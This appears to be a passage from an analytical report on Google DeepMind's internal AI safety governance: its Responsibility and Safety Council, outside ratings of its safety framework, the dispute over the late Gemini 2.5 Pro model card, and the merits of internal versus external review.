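Google had put ethics reviewers in its global affairs division before. Its Responsible Innovation team, which checked internal projects against the AI Principles, was part of the division's office of compliance and integrity, according to a Wired article reproduced by OODA Loop. In early 2024 Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the changes, that the team had lost its leader and that Google was restructuring it. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

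That team did not review Google's most advanced models. Wired reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that the merger that created Google DeepMind had given ethical reviews of models such as Gemini to the laboratory's Responsibility and Safety Council. So at the start of 2024 Google had one review group in global affairs and another alongside the people building Gemini. Wired's sources described the first group's restructuring but not its cause, so it would be unfair to blame the group's troubles on its place in the company. Still, the episode offers little reassurance to the staff Google was sending to global affairs.

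In the other precedent, Google moved teams in the opposite direction. In April 2024 it transferred the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind. Pichai wrote in Google's *Building for our AI future* that they were moving "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He presented this as part of a change in how the teams worked at crucial points in a model's development, and said it would make responsibility and accountability clearer. Google had also recently moved some other responsibility teams to its central Trust and Safety group, so not all of this work went to Google DeepMind.

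Some of the people who joined Google DeepMind in April 2024 may have been among the 90 whom Google decided to move out in 2026, though none of the accounts traces individual staff. The objection that the team would lose sight of Gemini's development closely resembles Google's earlier argument for moving people in. Google replied in 2026 that the move would bring responsibility teams closer to one another, but it did not explain why being close to the models had become less important.

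## How outsiders have judged the council and the framework

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders cannot watch the Responsibility and Safety Council at work, so they have to judge it by how Google has set it up and what the company publishes. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) break the design of such a body into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. They note that several attempts to set up such a board have failed.

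Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as described in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a company should also make someone, such as its head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that its risk management is adequate. A board committee or another independent body should oversee that work.

For an internal council, most of this comes down to things that anyone could check if the company published them:

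- who the members are
- whether they are independent of the people who build and sell the models
- whether the council can stop a release
- whether it can take a problem to the board without going through the executives it disagrees with
- what it has decided, or at least how often it has changed or rejected a project

Google DeepMind has published very little of this. It has named two co-chairs, described the other members as senior leaders, and given a detailed account of one review, for AlphaFold. A council that did badly on every point could still give excellent advice, but outsiders could not tell whether it did.

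### The ratings of 2025

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its panel of experts gives companies grades in six areas, including governance. In July 2025, its *AI Safety Index* gave Google DeepMind a C-, or 1.76 on a scale that runs to 4.3, which ranked it third of seven companies, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) ran a different kind of scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which listed actions that companies could take and scored them by percentage on what they had done. In July 2025, Google DeepMind had the highest planning score of the seven companies, at only 26%. It got 13% for sharing information about risks, well behind Anthropic (35%), OpenAI (32%) and xAI (28%). These scores are one person's judgements, and Stein-Perlman stopped updating the site in September 2025.

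Two December 2025 comparisons of companies' written frameworks give very different impressions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a group that helped to introduce such policies, checked twelve of them for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had all nine, as did five other policies. But METR recorded only whether each element was present. All twelve policies passed on accountability, which required only an intention to set up oversight, so passing doesn't show whether that oversight is any good.

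*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the quality of companies' frameworks and gave low scores. The median was about 18%, and a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would score 54%, three times as much. Low scores may be natural in such a young field, according to the report. Its main criticism is that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Google DeepMind's score of 10% for internal audit is a good example.

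SaferAI, another nonprofit, also rates companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, but its own panel does the grading. The institute also uses AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. Because of this overlap, any agreement between these ratings about Google DeepMind is weaker confirmation than agreement between fully independent ratings.

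### The reviews of 2026

The institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June. Google DeepMind again ranked third, with a C overall (2.01), the same letter grade as in the previous edition. It got a C for its safety framework and a C- for governance and accountability. Its overall score has risen by a quarter of a point in a year, but the institute has changed its indicators and added a panel member, so the rise may not mean much.

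The central criticism is that it "remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". Future of Life Institute staff prepared evidence sheets for the panel that compare the companies' arrangements:

| Company | Who decides on a release | Oversight by the board or a similar body |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A responsible scaling officer and the chief executive | The board and an independent trust receive the decisions, but may not be able to veto them |
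| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by a safety group they can overrule | A board committee can reverse the decision |
| Meta | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk | The board has general oversight; its power over releases is unspecified |
| Google DeepMind | No body identified | No committee named |

None of these companies gives an independent safety group the final say internally, except perhaps OpenAI through its board committee. But at the other three, outsiders at least know who is responsible.

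The sheets name the Responsibility and Safety Council only when describing version 2.0 of the framework, and their numbering of the bodies wrongly splits it into "Google DeepMind Responsibility" and "Safety Council". The error is small, but the sheets were the panel's main evidence, and a panellist could easily have thought these were two bodies.

A more serious gap is that the entry on decision-making leaves out the Launch Review forum. The institute was right that the framework identifies no decision-maker, but Google had identified the forum as one in its February report. This only partly answers the criticism, because Google has not said whether the forum can overrule the laboratory's leaders.

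The institute also found no internal or external audit function in the framework. The company checks its own compliance every year, which is better than nothing but a weak form of audit, because the company is assessing itself and whoever reads the results is unnamed.

In its reply to the institute's survey, Google DeepMind said that every policy, process and safeguard required by version 3.1 of the framework and by the risks found so far was "fully implemented and operational". This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can fully implement a framework that doesn't specify who can stop a release.

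One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. METR had counted version 3.0 among the eight policies with conditions for halting development. These judgments are compatible because METR didn't grade how firm the conditions were. The panel made similar complaints about Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the index as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement.

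Google does better at giving staff somewhere to report a review that they think has gone wrong. Its whistleblowing policy scored 5.6 out of 10, close to Anthropic's 5.7 and above OpenAI's 5.4. The policy covers breaches of the safety framework and has a separate channel for complaints about executives. But it isn't public, and much of the score rests on what Google told the institute. The panel also thought that Google's record did not match the policy, citing complaints of retaliation and staff dissent over military contracts. That evidence is mixed, because Google disputes one engineer's claim that it unfairly dismissed him for protesting against military work, and a judge dismissed another employee's whistleblowing claim, which had nothing to do with AI safety.

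The institute can't verify what any company in the index tells it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It is also a participant in the debate, since one indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A reader who rejects that call has reason to discount the information-sharing grade a little, but the findings about who can stop a release don't depend on that indicator.

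*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at the research group GovAI, reaches much the same view of governance from the framework's text alone. The reviewer liked most of the update, especially the tracked capability levels and stronger security against insiders and well-resourced attackers. Google DeepMind had said the new levels would help it spot less extreme risks sooner, and the reviewer agreed that this was good practice.

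The reviewer called the governance section "thin". It leaves open who makes each decision, how staff escalate a problem, whether anyone can stop a release and how the company settles disputes between teams. The framework also allows outside parties to be involved "as needed", but doesn't specify when or what they would be shown. Neither the review nor the framework mentions the Responsibility and Safety Council.

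### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

According to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*, Google and other companies promised at the May 2024 summit in Seoul to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. They also promised to disclose whether outside organisations, such as government safety institutes, had taken part in testing.

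A short model card followed in mid-April. By July Google had also published the longer technical report that describes the council's role in release decisions.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive. TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians from several parties had signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, probably because more signed later. The signatories called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust". They asked the company to clarify its commitments on deployment and government testing and to set a timeline for publishing safety evaluations, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK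 lawmakers* (2025).

Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers had examined the model. This answers a charge of not testing, but the letter mainly objected to the timing of the safety report, and Google's position on that is weak. A safety report is most useful before a launch, and millions of people could use the model before anyone outside could read how the company had assessed it.

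Still, Google got a B- for sharing information in the 2026 index, the same grade as OpenAI and well above Meta and xAI. PauseAI's British branch and British politicians had an obvious reason to pick Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't show how well the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the model. The council could have reviewed it thoroughly before 25 March or barely looked at it, and the public would have seen the same missing document.

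No internal body made publication a condition of the launch. Perhaps nobody had that job, or perhaps someone on the council or elsewhere raised the Seoul promise and was overruled, which would be more worrying.

### The case for reviewing inside the company

An internal council has advantages over the outside scrutiny that critics mostly want, and the biggest is access. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro got, at most, a version with its safety filters switched off. OpenAI went further with its own model and let testers use a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Senior staff at Google DeepMind can ask for either kind of version and can also question the people who trained the model.

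Outside testers aren't fully independent either. Google DeepMind pays them, publishes its own summary of their findings, and has the final say over what goes into a model card. The institute's panel saw the payments as a constraint on independence. The company answered that it checks testers' independence beforehand and that payment is "in no way conditional on the conclusions they reach". That is a fair answer about the money, since few specialists can work for free, but it doesn't address the company's control over what the public reads.

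Insiders can also act sooner. The committee that reviewed AlphaFold met every two weeks, whereas the 2014 ethics board, which had outside members, took more than eighteen months to hold its first meeting. Researchers may well be more open about an unfinished project with colleagues than with outsiders who might publish what they hear.

But none of these advantages requires keeping the council's membership or powers secret. Google DeepMind could name the members and say who can overrule them without showing anyone an unreleased model.

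One of Google DeepMind's survey answers is a reason both for internal review and for telling people more about it. The company said the version of its latest flagship model that it released was not the same one that went through the final safety evaluations. It had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" afterwards, which the model card summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention. The changes may have been as harmless as the company says, but only someone inside could check that before the launch, and Google DeepMind doesn't say whether anyone did.
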